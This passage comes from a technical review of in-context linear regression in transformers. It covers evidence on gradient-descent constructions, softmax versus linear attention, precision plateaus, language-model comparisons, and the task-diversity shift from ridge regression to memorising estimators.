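The best rate in the comparison corresponds to s = 1. (Hagiwara lists it as 0.5, but the reported errors fit a step size of 1 in the notation used here.) Four steps then miss the least-squares slope by a fraction (1 − V)⁴. When V is 0.8 or 1.2, this is only 0.16 per cent. The two methods differ much more when V is far from 1:

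| Variance V of the prompt's inputs | Slope after four steps, divided by the least-squares slope |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.68 |
| 0.8 | 0.998 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 4 | −80 |

The close agreement between 0.000061 and 0.000058 is also partly due to chance. The four-step method's squared error contains the eighth power of 1 − V, so a few unusual prompts dominate its average. Over the full distribution, four steps of size 1 would leave an error of about 0.0004.

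Hagiwara argues that a two-layer network is probably too small to take four gradient steps. The July paper builds two steps with three layers, the first of which subtracts the means. With two layers, the same layout would allow only one step, which has more than 700 times the network's error. This is a good argument against plain gradient descent, at least in the layout Hagiwara considered.

The argument is weaker against GD++, the iteration that deeper linear transformers learned in von Oswald and colleagues' experiments. For a single centred input, two GD++ layers with well-chosen constants leave a slope error of about 0.75(1 − V)³, smaller than the error after three plain gradient steps. The intercept would not need a separate layer, because the constant 1 in each token can serve as a second input. Such a network would have to work around the layer normalisation. Its error of roughly 0.0006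 would have been competitive in July, but it would be less accurate than November's best run.

A better test would change the variance of the inputs. Multiplying every x-value in a prompt, including the query, by 1.41 and leaving the y-values alone would raise V from about 1 to about 2. The least-squares prediction would stay the same, but four gradient steps of size 1 would fit a nearly flat line. Halving the x-values would also distinguish the methods, because the same four steps would recover only about two thirds of the slope.

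Other changes to the prompts would be less useful. Zhang and colleagues showed that a trained linear attention layer tolerates changes in how the y-values are generated and in the query distribution, provided the prompts are long.

*Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models* (2023) reports a test of the required kind on a related task, in which each prompt's coefficients come from a finite set of vectors. The test multiplied the inputs by factors from 0.33 to 3, so their variance ranged from about 0.1 to 9. The trained transformer was somewhat robust to factors of 0.33, 0.5 and 2, but not to much larger shifts. The ideal predictor for the task was less sensitive to the scaling than the transformer.

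Failing such a test would not by itself show that a network runs gradient descent. Liu and colleagues trained a 12-layer softmax transformer on least-squares problems and then made the target values ten times larger. The transformer's squared error grew by a factor of 10⁸, while gradient descent with a fixed number of steps kept roughly the same precision. The transformer matched neither algorithm outside its training range. The pattern of errors at several variances would therefore be more informative about Hagiwara's networks than a single failure.

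Intervening on the normalisation would test the mechanism more directly. If σ in the second layer were fixed at its average value, the constructed network could no longer adapt its step size to the prompt. It would take one ordinary gradient step, and its error should rise from less than 0.0001 to about 0.04. The error of a trained network that divides in the same way should rise by a similar amount.

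Training on prompts with widely different input variances would also help. No fixed step size suits all of them, so an accurate network would have to adapt to V in some way. The correlation between 1/σ and 1/V would then be a more demanding test, because V would vary by much more than its present standard deviation of about 0.2.

### What Hagiwara leaves open

Hagiwara attributes the differences between the trained and constructed networks to equivalent weights, meaning different weights that compute the same function. For example, if one attention layer takes tokens of the form (1, a, b) and another takes (1, a, a + b), a small change in one weight matrix gives both the same output.

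But Hagiwara did not find a transformation that turns the trained weights into the constructed ones. The evidence from November's first run supports a functional match on ordinary prompts and a partial mechanistic match, though it does not establish a weight match.

The remaining runs are also unexplained. In the July paper, Hagiwara accepts that the same architecture may solve the task in several ways, citing the accurate run with the low correlation. The November paper adds that the network's small size may favour the closed form, and that gradient descent may become effective in larger networks. If so, even a clear success here would not show what deeper transformers learn.

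The role of the l1 penalty is uncertain, even though the July results were similar without it. The November paper calls the penalty unnatural, says it may bias the predictions, and leaves training without it to future work. The penalty seems to have helped concentrate the output in one entry of each token, which made the regression analysis easier.

Both experiments also depend on using the least-squares prediction as the target. If the targets were noisy y-values instead, the best predictor would be ridge regression, though with 50 examples and so little noise, its predictions would be almost identical to those of least squares. The noise would mainly make the function harder to learn. Its variance of 0.04 is about 700 times the error of November's best network, so with only 5,000 training prompts, it could easily hide the small differences between an exact division and a good approximation.

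## Do softmax transformers carry out these algorithms or only approximate their answers?

A single softmax layer with two or more heads comes very close to carrying out one gradient step. Deeper softmax transformers approximate the answers of least squares or ridge regression, but their errors stop falling long before those of a numerical algorithm would. They therefore cannot be implementing gradient descent exactly. They may be implementing it inexactly, but experiments so far have not identified what they compute.

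### What matching predictions can show

In early work on trained regression transformers, Garg and colleagues compared the predictions of their 12-layer network with those of least squares and some cruder methods. One of these estimated the coefficients by averaging yᵢxᵢ over the prompt, which is the same as taking one gradient step of size 1 from zero. With 20 variables and 40 examples, that method has a normalised squared error of 21/40, or about 0.53. The transformer's error was 0.0006, so a single gradient step cannot explain its predictions.

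They also held the examples fixed and measured how the prediction changed with the query, which reveals the coefficients the network has in effect fitted. With at least 20 examples, these coefficients pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the true ones. With fewer, they matched the part of the true coefficients that the examples determine, which is what least squares returns when it chooses the smallest solution that fits the examples.

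Akyürek and colleagues extended the comparison to noisy data. They trained transformers on problems with 8 variables and checked which textbook method came closest to the transformers' predictions. Least squares was closest when the data had no noise, and ridge regression was closest when it did. The best-fitting ridge penalty, λ, was always the ratio of the noise variance to the coefficient variance, which is the optimal choice. When that ratio was 1/4, for example, the average squared difference between the transformer's predictions and those of ridge with λ = 1/4 was 0.000033, compared with 0.0015 for least squares.

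These matches are only weak evidence about the mechanism. On Gaussian problems, the loss of any predictor, like that of the single linear layer, is a constant plus the predictor's average squared difference from the optimal ridge predictor. A network with a nearly minimal loss must therefore give nearly the same answers as ridge regression on average, however it computes them.

Smaller networks are more informative because they cannot reach the minimum loss. Akyürek and colleagues trained networks of different depths on noiseless data. One-layer networks came closest to a single gradient step, although the fit was poor. Networks with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to least squares. Ridge regression is not the best predictor for noiseless data, so the match with it does not follow from low loss alone.

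But even that match does not show that the network computes the ridge solution, because a few gradient steps can give the same answer. Suppose XᵀX has eigenvalues 3 and 8. Ridge regression with λ = 1 recovers 3/4 of the true coefficient in the first direction and 8/9 in the second. Two gradient steps of size 1/6 on the summed squared error, starting from zero, recover the same fractions. The preference for the smallest solution is not decisive either, since gradient descent from zero also converges to that solution.

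Akyürek and colleagues accepted that their behavioural results did not identify the algorithm, so they trained small auxiliary models, called probes, to read two quantities from the hidden states of a 16-layer network. The vector Xᵀy became readable around layer 7 and the least-squares coefficients around layer 12. That order fits both gradient descent and the closed form, since both need Xᵀy to compute the coefficients. Nonlinear probes did better than linear ones, although the hand-built constructions store both quantities linearly. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present, and the network may not use it.

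### How two softmax heads take a gradient step

One-layer networks are simple enough to read directly from their weights. He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, trained single softmax layers with several heads from random starting weights and found the same pattern consistently. In each head, the part of the key–query product that acts on the inputs became a multiple ω of the identity, and the output depended only on the y-values, multiplied by a number v. A head with these weights predicts

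v Σᵢ pᵢyᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(ω xᵢ·x_q).

This is a weighted average of the y-values. When ω is positive, examples whose inputs point in the same direction as the query get more weight.

The heads divided into a positive and a negative group. Within each head ω and v had the same sign, the size of ω was nearly equal across heads, and the v's added up to about zero. In a network with two heads, one therefore has the weights (ω, v) and the other (−ω, −v). To see what they compute together, take a small ω. The softmax weights are then approximately

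pᵢ ≈ (1/N) [1 + ω (xᵢ − x̄)·x_q],

where x̄ is the mean of the prompt's inputs. The first term gives each head a multiple of the average y-value, and these multiples cancel because the v's add up to zero. The second terms reinforce each other, and the layer predicts

(2ωv/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)·x_q.

This is one gradient step of size 2ωv from zero, except that the layer subtracts the mean from the inputs. He et al. call it debiased gradient descent.

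The approximation improves as ω shrinks, provided that v grows to compensate. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3) and the query 3, a debiased step of size 1 predicts 0.75. With ω = 0.01 and v = 50, the two softmax heads predict 0.7499. With ω = 1 and v = 0.5, which give the same nominal step size, they predict 0.45. According to He and colleagues, training drives ω towards zero.

For Gaussian inputs with mean zero, subtracting the measured mean raises the lowest possible error exactly as much as losing one example. In the earlier case of ten dimensions and ten examples, that error rises from 5.24 to 5.5. So in this setting, two softmax heads in the small-ω regime can come close to a linear attention layer but not beat it.

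A single softmax head has no second head to cancel the leftover term, v times the average y-value. If ω were tiny, v would have to be large, and this term would swamp the prediction. The single head instead ends up with a larger ω, of order 1/√d in d dimensions, and acts as a kernel smoother, which averages the y-values of examples similar to the query. He and colleagues found that it has higher error than the multi-head layer. Two heads seem to be enough, since adding more gave no further gain in earlier experiments that they cite.

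They also describe the multi-head layer as nearly optimal "up to a proportional factor", and that factor can be large. With 5 dimensions, 40 examples, coefficients with total variance 1 and noise with variance 0.1, the best debiased step has an error of about 0.14 beyond the noise in the query's own y-value, compared with about 0.015 for ridge regression.

When the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the trained softmax layer applies a preconditioner, as linear attention does, so the one-layer results for the two agree closely. The evidence for softmax is again stronger on what training produces than on why. He and colleagues explain the patterns using a simplified layer and an approximate loss, but the evidence that the full layer learns them from random weights is still experimental.

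### Long prompts make softmax linear

Softmax and linear attention also agree on an infinitely long prompt of zero-mean Gaussian inputs, even when the scores are not small. Weighting a zero-mean Gaussian with covariance Σ by exp(a·x) gives another Gaussian with the same covariance and mean Σa, so the softmax average of the inputs is Σa. Linear attention averages x(x·a), which also gives Σa. For other inputs the two can differ greatly. If x is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the softmax average is tanh(a), which never exceeds 1, while linear attention gives a.

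Boursier and Boyer (2026), in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, used this fact to extend the convergence theorem for linear attention to softmax attention. They train a softmax layer with gradient flow, starting from the same kind of small, structured weights that Zhang, Frei and Bartlett used. With long enough prompts, the layer's final error is arbitrarily close to the best possible. The result allows inputs with unequal variances, which previous convergence proofs for softmax regression did not.

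The theorem does not specify how long the prompts must be, but a rough calculation suggests they may have to be very long. In the infinite-prompt solution for inputs with identity covariance, the scores of different examples have a variance of about √d for a typical query, so a few examples receive most of the weight. The softmax average is then about as noisy as a plain average over a ninth of the examples in five dimensions, and over roughly one in 22,000 in a hundred dimensions. Training on shorter prompts can reduce this noise by producing smaller scores, and two heads can nearly eliminate it by the cancellation described above.

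A small error also doesn't guarantee that the softmax layer's weights match the linear layer's. Boursier and Boyer show that, if the prompts are long enough, the softmax layer's weights come close to the linear layer's final weights at some point in training. They do not prove that the weights stay there when training continues on prompts of a fixed length.

The experiments used five dimensions, noisy y-values and ordinary random starting weights. Linear attention had a lower error than softmax attention at every prompt length, but the gap narrowed as the prompts grew. The two layers' weights also followed increasingly similar paths during training when they shared a random seed.

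He et al. reached an apparently opposite conclusion, that softmax attention outperforms linear attention, when they compared how well trained layers handle prompts longer than those seen in training. Softmax weights always sum to one, so a softmax layer takes an average whatever the prompt length. A linear layer that doesn't divide by the number of examples, N, adds up its terms, so its effective step grows with the prompt. In the earlier ten-dimensional example, such a layer trained on 10 examples would have an error of about 18 on prompts of 40, worse than always predicting zero. With division by N built in, as in Boursier and Boyer's experiments, the error would be 3.4. The disagreement is therefore more about normalisation than about the exponential in the softmax.

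### A convergence proof for many layers, with a different optimiser

None of these proofs covers several softmax layers trained at once. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention*, by Goel, Soltanolkotabi and Bartlett, gives such a proof for any number of layers, but with a different optimiser and task.

At every layer, the optimiser, Hera-PSD, measures the covariance of the incoming tokens and takes gradient steps in coordinates that undo this covariance, rather than in the raw weights. In the original coordinates, this amounts to preconditioning the outer training, whereas the preconditioning in earlier sections was part of the inner algorithm. Hera-PSD also ties each layer's value matrix to its key–query matrix so that their product can only add a positive semidefinite correction. The theorem also requires a penalty that keeps the factors balanced. Under these conditions, when training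 starts from small Gaussian weights, the error above the noise level falls exponentially with the number of steps, down to a remainder. This remainder shrinks roughly like one over the number of training samples, and adding layers does not weaken the bound.

The task is ordinary regression on one fixed linear map. The tokens contain only inputs, and the y-values appear only as training targets. The network can store the map in its weights and never has to infer a new function from a prompt, so the theorem cannot show that training finds an in-context algorithm. The map must also meet a condition. With identity input covariance, the network could learn to double its inputs but not to halve them, because the skip connections already pass the inputs through and the layers can only add to them.

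The accompanying experiment suggests that the choice of coordinates matters in practice. In forecasting a chaotic system, three-layer networks trained with Hera, a simpler variant without the tying, reached a test error of 0.041. The error was 2.22 with AdamW, a common version of Adam, and 1.83 with Muon. However, the theorem doesn't cover Hera, and the task isn't in-context regression.

### Where trained transformers stop improving

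High-precision tests can distinguish methods whose ordinary error curves look identical. On a well-behaved noiseless problem, gradient descent keeps getting more accurate until it reaches the limit of the computer's arithmetic, a mean squared error of about 10⁻¹⁴ for 32-bit numbers. If each layer of a transformer carried out one iteration, deeper networks should approach that error.

Liu and colleagues tested this on noiseless problems with 5 variables and 20 examples. At first, the error of trained softmax transformers fell faster with depth than that of gradient descent, a pattern that has led others to propose that transformers use Newton's method. The transformers' error then levelled off, and networks with 32 and 64 layers had almost the same error. The deepest reached about 10⁻⁸, roughly a million times the limit set by arithmetic precision.

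The transformer also differs from least squares and gradient descent from zero in the test with larger targets, mentioned in the previous section. Both algorithms are linear in the y-values, so if all the y-values grow tenfold, the prediction should too, and its squared error should grow a hundredfold. The transformer's squared error grew by a factor of 10⁸. A layer of the kind that He and colleagues found would scale its prediction correctly, since it uses the y-values only in its averages, not in its scores. The deep network must therefore handle the y-values nonlinearly somewhere, perhaps in its layer normalisation or its MLPs.

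The levelling-off is weaker evidence against an iterative method than it seems, because an iterative method with a small error in each step would also level off. Suppose each layer halves the remaining error but adds a new error of 0.00005. After many layers the total settles at about 0.0001, a squared error of 10⁻⁸, and more depth brings no improvement. The plateau therefore rules out accurate gradient descent, but not a slightly inaccurate version. Errors in the network's multiplications could also grow quickly outside the training range, which would explain the failure on larger targets.

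### Can softmax attention multiply?

Gradient descent requires copying entries between tokens, applying linear maps and multiplying. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on each operation separately. Two layers were enough to copy entries or apply a linear map with an error of 10⁻⁸. On multiplication, the error was still about 10⁻⁶ with eight layers, and two-layer networks improved little with more heads, wider tokens or larger MLPs.

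Part of the reason is that one softmax layer with a single head cannot square its inputs exactly, as Liu and colleagues proved, so it cannot multiply arbitrary numbers exactly either. The layer outputs averages of value vectors, which are linear in the tokens, so its output can grow at most in proportion to the largest token, while squares grow faster.

This limit rules out exact computation but still allows good approximations. The two-head arrangement multiplies approximately by subtracting two nearly equal averages. Smaller scores make the result more accurate until the subtraction loses too many digits to rounding. With 32-bit numbers, the best score size gives a squared error of a few times 10⁻¹⁰ for products of ordinary size. More heads could cancel some of the remaining error.

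Training length also matters. When Liu and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on multiplication for a thousand times as many steps, the error fell by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Ordinary training had therefore stopped before the networks reached the limit of what they could express.

### Expression and optimisation

Liu and colleagues used polynomial architectures to remove the limit on what the model can express. Their main example, a gated convolution called BaseConv, combines tokens with fixed filters and multiplies the results entry by entry. They set its weights by hand to run gradient descent and confirmed that rounding errors did not build up, even over 100 layers. The table compares this construction with trained networks.

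| Network | Weights | Task | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, up to 64 layers | Standard training | Least-squares answer | about 10⁻⁸ |
| Softmax, 8 layers | Standard training | Multiplication | about 10⁻⁶ |
| Gated convolution, up to 100 layers | Set by hand | Gradient descent | about 10⁻¹³ |
| Gated convolution | Standard training | Least-squares answer | about 10⁻⁵ |
| Gated convolution, 3 layers | New training recipe | One gradient | 5 × 10⁻¹³ |
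| Gated convolution, 6 layers | New training recipe | Four gradient steps | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The third and fourth rows give the clearest evidence of an optimisation problem. Training gated convolutions on the final answer leaves an error about 10⁸ times larger than setting their weights by hand. Small convolutional networks did no better than transformers, and the largest did 100 times worse than transformers of the same size. The comparison is complicated because Liu and colleagues replaced only the attention in a standard transformer, leaving its MLPs and layer normalisation in place. In a separate test, adding those parts raised the error by a factor of up to a million.

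To find out what goes wrong in training, they simplified the task. The network received a regression problem and a current guess, and had to output the gradient of the squared error at that guess. A three-layer gated convolution can do this exactly. But with standard training, its error stopped falling even though neither the gradients nor the learning rate had reached zero.

They identified the cause as noise from minibatches, the small random samples of problems used to compute each training gradient. They drew several minibatches at the same weights and measured whether their gradients pointed in similar directions. When the agreement dropped, progress stopped. Adam probably makes this worse because it divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so the weights keep moving by about the learning rate even when the gradients are tiny and mostly random.

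The new recipe lowers the learning rate while the minibatch gradients agree and raises it when they stop agreeing, to keep training from stalling. It also averages Adam's updates over time, which by itself reduced the final error by a factor of up to 100,000. With both changes, gated convolutions and linear attention learned to output a single gradient with an error of about 10⁻¹³.

To solve a whole regression problem, Liu and colleagues then placed the trained network inside an ordinary gradient descent loop, where it supplied the gradient at every iteration. The solutions had an error of about 10⁻¹². As in Huang and colleagues' experiment with written-out steps, the researchers chose the algorithm and the network learned one part of it. When the network had to produce the result of several steps at once, the recipe worked for up to four steps, but training became unstable beyond that. Layer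 normalisation restored stability but raised the error at least a thousandfold.

Architecture and training both limit precision, at different points. Softmax attention cannot multiply exactly, which matters if a network is meant to reach machine precision. In networks that can multiply, the error of 10⁻⁵ comes from training, although the diagnosis of minibatch noise applies directly only to the simpler gradient task. It is still unclear how much each cause contributes to the softmax transformers' error of 10⁻⁸. Training softmax networks on single gradients with the new recipe would help to separate the two.

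Even an error near machine precision does not guarantee that the network has learned the general algorithm. Liu and colleagues tested their two trained architectures in the loop on problems with larger coefficients. The gated convolution remained fairly accurate, but linear attention, which had also reached an error of about 10⁻¹³ on the training distribution, diverged once the coefficients' scale exceeded about four times its training value. This is probably because its three layers can form products of many more factors than a gradient contains. Small contributions from these products would be undetectable at the training scale but grow very quickly with the size of the inputs.

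### Language models

The regression results do not carry over directly to language models, which learn from ordinary text instead of regression prompts. Shen and colleagues compared in-context learning in LLaMA-7B with fine-tuning the same model on the same one to eight examples. The two methods gave different accuracies and favoured different words. In-context learning was also more sensitive to the order of the examples, even when the fine-tuning used optimisers for which order matters. This is good evidence that in-context learning differs from fine-tuning, but weaker evidence against an internal gradient step of the kind found in regression, which would update a small implicit model held in the activations. Shen and colleagues tried to imitate such a model by fine-tuning one layer's value matrix, but they could not test every part of the network that might contain it. They also conceded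 that the universal equivalence they tested may be too strong a hypothesis.

In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) re-examined the best-known claim that language models imitate fine-tuning, made by Dai and colleagues. They measured whether putting examples in the prompt changed the attention outputs in a similar direction to fine-tuning on those examples, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. Over five tasks, the similarity averaged about 0.09 both for a trained model and for an untrained one that cannot learn in context. On a second measure, based on attention scores, the trained model scored 0.22 and the untrained one 0.15. A modified gradient descent that updates each layer without information from later layers raised the similarity, but it stayed low. Deutch and colleagues also stress that regression studies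 use "gradient descent" in a different sense, to mean steps on a small implicit function, so their negative result does not contradict the regression findings.

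## When two solutions fit the training tasks, which one does training choose and keep?

When a transformer trains on a limited set of regression tasks, it often approaches ridge regression first and then shifts to an estimator that works well only on the tasks in the set. With very few tasks, it learns the specialised estimator directly. With enough tasks, it stays close to ridge regression for as long as researchers have trained it. Researchers still disagree about the cause of this well-established pattern.

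### Two rival predictors

Most of the experiments described so far drew a new coefficient vector for every prompt. Training can instead use a fixed set of M coefficient vectors, or tasks, and pick one for each prompt. The inputs and noise are still new each time, so memorising whole prompts doesn't help, but the model can now benefit from memorising the tasks.

Ridge regression ignores the set and works for any task. Its rival is the Bayes estimator that assumes the task is one of the M in the set. It works out how well each stored task explains the prompt and averages the tasks accordingly:

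ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−(1/2σ²) Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)²),

where σ² is the noise variance. No predictor has a lower average error on the training tasks than this memorising estimator.

For example, take two tasks, w = 1 and w = −1, noise with variance 1, and a prompt with the single example x = 1, y = 0.5. Ridge regression with λ = 1 estimates w as 0.5/(1 + 1) = 0.25. For the memorising estimator, the exponentials are exp(−0.125) = 0.88 for w = 1 and exp(−1.125) = 0.32 for w = −1. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the estimate is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46, which is tanh(0.5).

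The table gives the expected squared error in w when every example has x = 1. The new tasks come from a standard Gaussian.

| Examples | Tasks | Ridge regression | Memorising estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The two training tasks | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 | New tasks | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 10 | The two training tasks | 0.09 | 0.002 |
| 10 | New tasks | 0.09 | 0.41 |

With ten examples, the memorising estimator is almost exact on the training tasks, but it pushes nearly all other coefficients to 1 or −1.

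Training can choose between the two solutions only if the network can approximate both, and a single linear attention layer can't. Its best weights depend on these two tasks only through the average of w², which is 1 for this pair and also for a standard Gaussian. A layer trained on just these two tasks would therefore learn the same gradient step as one trained on an unlimited supply of tasks drawn from that Gaussian.

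### The task-diversity threshold

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) ran the standard experiment on this question in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They drew M 8-variable tasks from a standard Gaussian and trained an 8-layer transformer on prompts of up to 16 examples, with noise of variance 0.25. A standard run had 500,000 steps of 256 prompts each. They then compared the network's predictions with those of both estimators, on the training tasks and on new ones.

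With up to about 64 training tasks, the network performed like the memorising estimator and did badly on new tasks. With more training tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. The memorising estimator also approaches ridge regression as the number of tasks grows, but it needs many more tasks to do so.

Raventós and colleagues trained for longer by increasing the number of prompts per task while keeping the number of tasks, M, fixed. Between 2¹⁰ and 2¹⁴ tasks, more training favoured memorisation and moved the network's predictions away from ridge regression. The effect reversed somewhere between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), at what they call the task-diversity threshold. Above it, more training brought the network closer to ridge regression. The network therefore does not reach the lowest possible training loss, because the memorising estimator would still do better on the training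 tasks.

To test whether the network was simply storing the tasks imprecisely, they replaced each stored task in the memorising estimator with a small Gaussian cloud and chose the width that gave the best results on new tasks. The transformer still outperformed this blurred estimator.

The threshold depends on the network, the training method and the data. A smaller, 4-layer network had a threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, and making it deeper or wider raised the threshold. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights throughout training, lowered the threshold but also made the predictions less accurate. The threshold rose only from about 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁶ tasks when the number of variables rose from 8 to 32.

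### Networks that approach ridge regression and leave it

Raventós and colleagues also saw that, below the threshold, the small network's distance to ridge regression first fell and then rose during training. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues studied this pattern, which they call transient ridge, in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025). They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters for 150,000 steps, some on sets of 1 to 2¹⁵ tasks and others on an unlimited supply. All the networks started from the same random weights, and each task set contained the smaller ones.

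They measured the departure in two main ways, one of which was the loss on prompts from new Gaussian tasks. This loss falls as a network approaches ridge regression and rises as it specialises. The table shows when it was lowest.

| Tasks | Course of training | Step with the lowest loss on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Directly to the memorising estimator | Almost immediately |
| 6 and 8 | A partial approach to ridge regression, then memorising | 1,400 to 1,900 |
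| 16 to 128 | Close to ridge regression, then memorising | 2,600 to 14,700 |
| 182 and 256 | Close to ridge regression, then part of the way back | 24,900 to 29,700 |
| 362 or more | To ridge regression, with no clear departure | 28,300 or later |

For the other measurement, they recorded every network's predictions on the same 512 prompts at 2,203 points in training. The prompts all came from one task that every training set contained. They applied principal component analysis to the combined record and plotted each network's path. The second component separated ridge regression from memorising, although they had not built either estimator into the analysis. For intermediate numbers of tasks, the paths bent towards ridge regression and then turned away.

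Even a random walk produces smooth curves with turning points when analysed this way. Carroll and colleagues trust the turns in the plot only because they coincide with the rise in loss on new tasks. This agreement is important because the plot's two components capture only 27.5 per cent of the variation.

These results show only that the networks' outputs match those of the estimators on ordinary prompts. Carroll and colleagues say it is unclear whether their networks faithfully approximate either estimator on every input. The experiment also used only one set of starting weights, so it cannot show how often training from other random weights would follow the same course.

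Carroll and colleagues place the boundary at a few hundred tasks, far below the 2¹⁴ that Raventós and colleagues found. The two studies used different networks and noise levels, and they also defined the boundary differently. Carroll and colleagues classify a network by where it ended up after training, while Raventós and colleagues asked which way further training would push it. Judged by where it ended up, the Raventós network had also begun to move away from the memorising estimator at about 64 tasks.

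### Loss against complexity

Training first approaches ridge regression, even though the memorising estimator has a lower loss, and later moves away from it. To explain both, Carroll and colleagues propose that training trades off loss against complexity, and that the balance shifts as training goes on.

They borrow the idea from Bayesian statistics. With n data points, the Bayesian cost of the region around a solution is approximately

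n × loss + λ × log n,

where λ is the local learning coefficient, an effective count of the parameters that the solution depends on. (This λ is unrelated to the ridge penalty.) Directions in which the weights can move without raising the loss make it smaller. Since n grows faster than log n, a simple solution can win at first and then lose to a more accurate one. If the memorising solution's loss is lower by 0.01 and its λ is higher by 50, the balance tips at about 54,500 data points. If a larger task set shrinks the difference in loss to 0.001, it tips at about 670,000.

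Carroll and colleagues estimated λ by randomly perturbing the weights of the fully trained networks and measuring how much the loss rose. As predicted, λ increased with the number of memorised tasks and overtook the value for ridge regression at about the point where transient ridge began. Above 32 tasks, however, λ stopped increasing, which the theory does not predict. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these networks may not have fully memorised the tasks.

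Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned a similar idea into a numerical prediction. They model the network's output as a blend of the two estimators, in which the memorising one has weight 1/(1 + e^(−η)) and

η = γN^(1−α) × (loss difference) − (complexity difference).

N is the number of training steps. Each estimator's complexity is the compressed size of its code and data, including the stored tasks, raised to a power β. At η = 0 the estimators have equal weight, so the predicted coefficient in the two-task example would be about 0.36, halfway between 0.25 and 0.46.

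After α, β and γ were fitted to part of the data from each set of 11 training runs, the formula predicted the regression networks' outputs with an average R² of 0.97, which is impressive for three free parameters. The formula also implies that the time until memorisation dominates depends steeply on the loss difference. If α were 0.5, halving the difference would quadruple the time, even if complexity stayed the same.

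Wurgaft and colleagues tested this timing prediction on a simpler task, in which the network estimates the proportions of coloured balls in an urn. The time the network took to reach the midpoint between the two estimators grew more than proportionally with the number of tasks. In Carroll and colleagues' regression runs, the time of closest approach also grew faster than the number of tasks, if time is measured by adding up the learning rates instead of counting steps. Going from 16 to 128 tasks, an eightfold increase, delayed it by a factor of about 33 on that measure. The delay in steps was only a factor of 5.7, but the learning rate was still rising steadily at that stage, so later steps were larger.

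The good fit is weaker support for the complexity explanation than it appears. Compressed code size is a poor guide to how hard an estimator is for a transformer to implement, and the fitted power β compensates for much of the difference. For instance, β falls as the network's MLPs get wider. In one group of classification experiments the measure failed, and Wurgaft and colleagues corrected it by multiplying the general estimator's code size by five. A formula in which one predictor gradually gains on another would also fit if the cause were a difference in learning speed rather than in complexity.

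### A race between two circuits

On the speed account, training ends up with whichever solution it can build first. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) presents an early model of this account for classification. In the best experimental test, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), Gibson, Cui and Reddy trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. The two competing solutions closely match those in regression. The network can estimate the transition probabilities from the prompt, which works for any chain, or identify which of K training chains produced the prompt and recall that chain's probabilities.

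Gibson and colleagues found that networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains never built the general circuit. They explain this with a simple model in which the output is a weighted mixture of the two circuits' predictions. Each circuit's gradient is multiplied by its share of the mixture, so a circuit that gets ahead learns faster and the other learns more slowly. The general circuit takes about the same time to form whatever the number of chains, but memorisation slows as the number grows. Near 94 chains, the two take similar times. Networks trained on the same distribution of chains from 64 random seeds either built the general circuit early or did not build it within 50,000 steps, so near such a boundary training reaches a given solution only with some probability.

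They then changed how fast the network learned each solution. In one experiment, they reduced the gradient that builds part of the general circuit, without changing what the network computes for given weights. This roughly doubled the number of chains needed for training to favour the general circuit over memorisation. In another, they sped up memorisation by giving the network the identity of the chain it was reading, which raised the number needed about tenfold.

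With between 94 and roughly 7,000 chains, the network used the general circuit at first and memorised the chains later, as in transient ridge. Gibson and colleagues estimated the upper limit by extrapolation. The delay before memorisation grew like 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of chains, so it would be 4 times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000, and 144 times as long with 6,500. They attribute the upper limit to capacity. In a simplified model of the memorising circuit, the main bottleneck was the part that converts a chain's identity into its transition probabilities.

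### What linear attention adds

Learning speed can be calculated exactly for a single layer of linear attention, although such a layer can't represent either of the rival solutions. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* analyses one trained repeatedly on a fixed collection of prompts, each with its own task. Because the layer's output is linear in its trainable weights, the weights approach their final values exponentially along each direction in weight space, at a rate set by the curvature of the loss in that direction. The layer can memorise the particular prompts, which differs from storing a set of tasks. But in this model, curvature alone can determine the order of learning, without a separate preference for simple solutions.

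Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, asked whether diversity also speeds up learning of the general algorithm. They use "diversity" in a different sense, one that depends on how many directions are not shared between groups of tasks. Each group is Gaussian and confined to its own subspace. The grouped tasks shorten the initial plateau in the loss compared with a single Gaussian over all the same directions. Under gradient flow, the layer first learns the directions that all groups share and then quickly learns the rest. The derivation assumes a form for the solution. The trained layer handles new tasks that combine the training directions but fails on directions that no training task used.

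This result suggests that varied data could help the general solution by making it faster to learn, as well as by making its rival slower to learn. It does not test ridge regression against the memorising estimator, because every group contains infinitely many tasks. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) reports a related trend for tasks whose outputs depend on one linear combination of the inputs. With 1.2 million training prompts in total, raising the number of tasks from 24 to 192 narrowed the performance gap between seen and unseen tasks in both kinds of model studied. In one kind, part of the narrowing came from worse performance on the training tasks.

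### Testing the explanations against each other

The broad pattern can't separate the explanations. Both predict immediate memorisation with few tasks and a temporary general solution with an intermediate number.

Gibson and colleagues' change to the gradient distinguishes between the two explanations. It moved the boundary by a factor of two without altering the loss or complexity of either solution, which a trade-off between fixed losses and fixed complexities cannot explain. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula might fit the result with new values of α and γ, but those constants would then describe speed. The other intervention, telling the network which chain it is reading, is less decisive because it makes memorisation simpler as well as faster.

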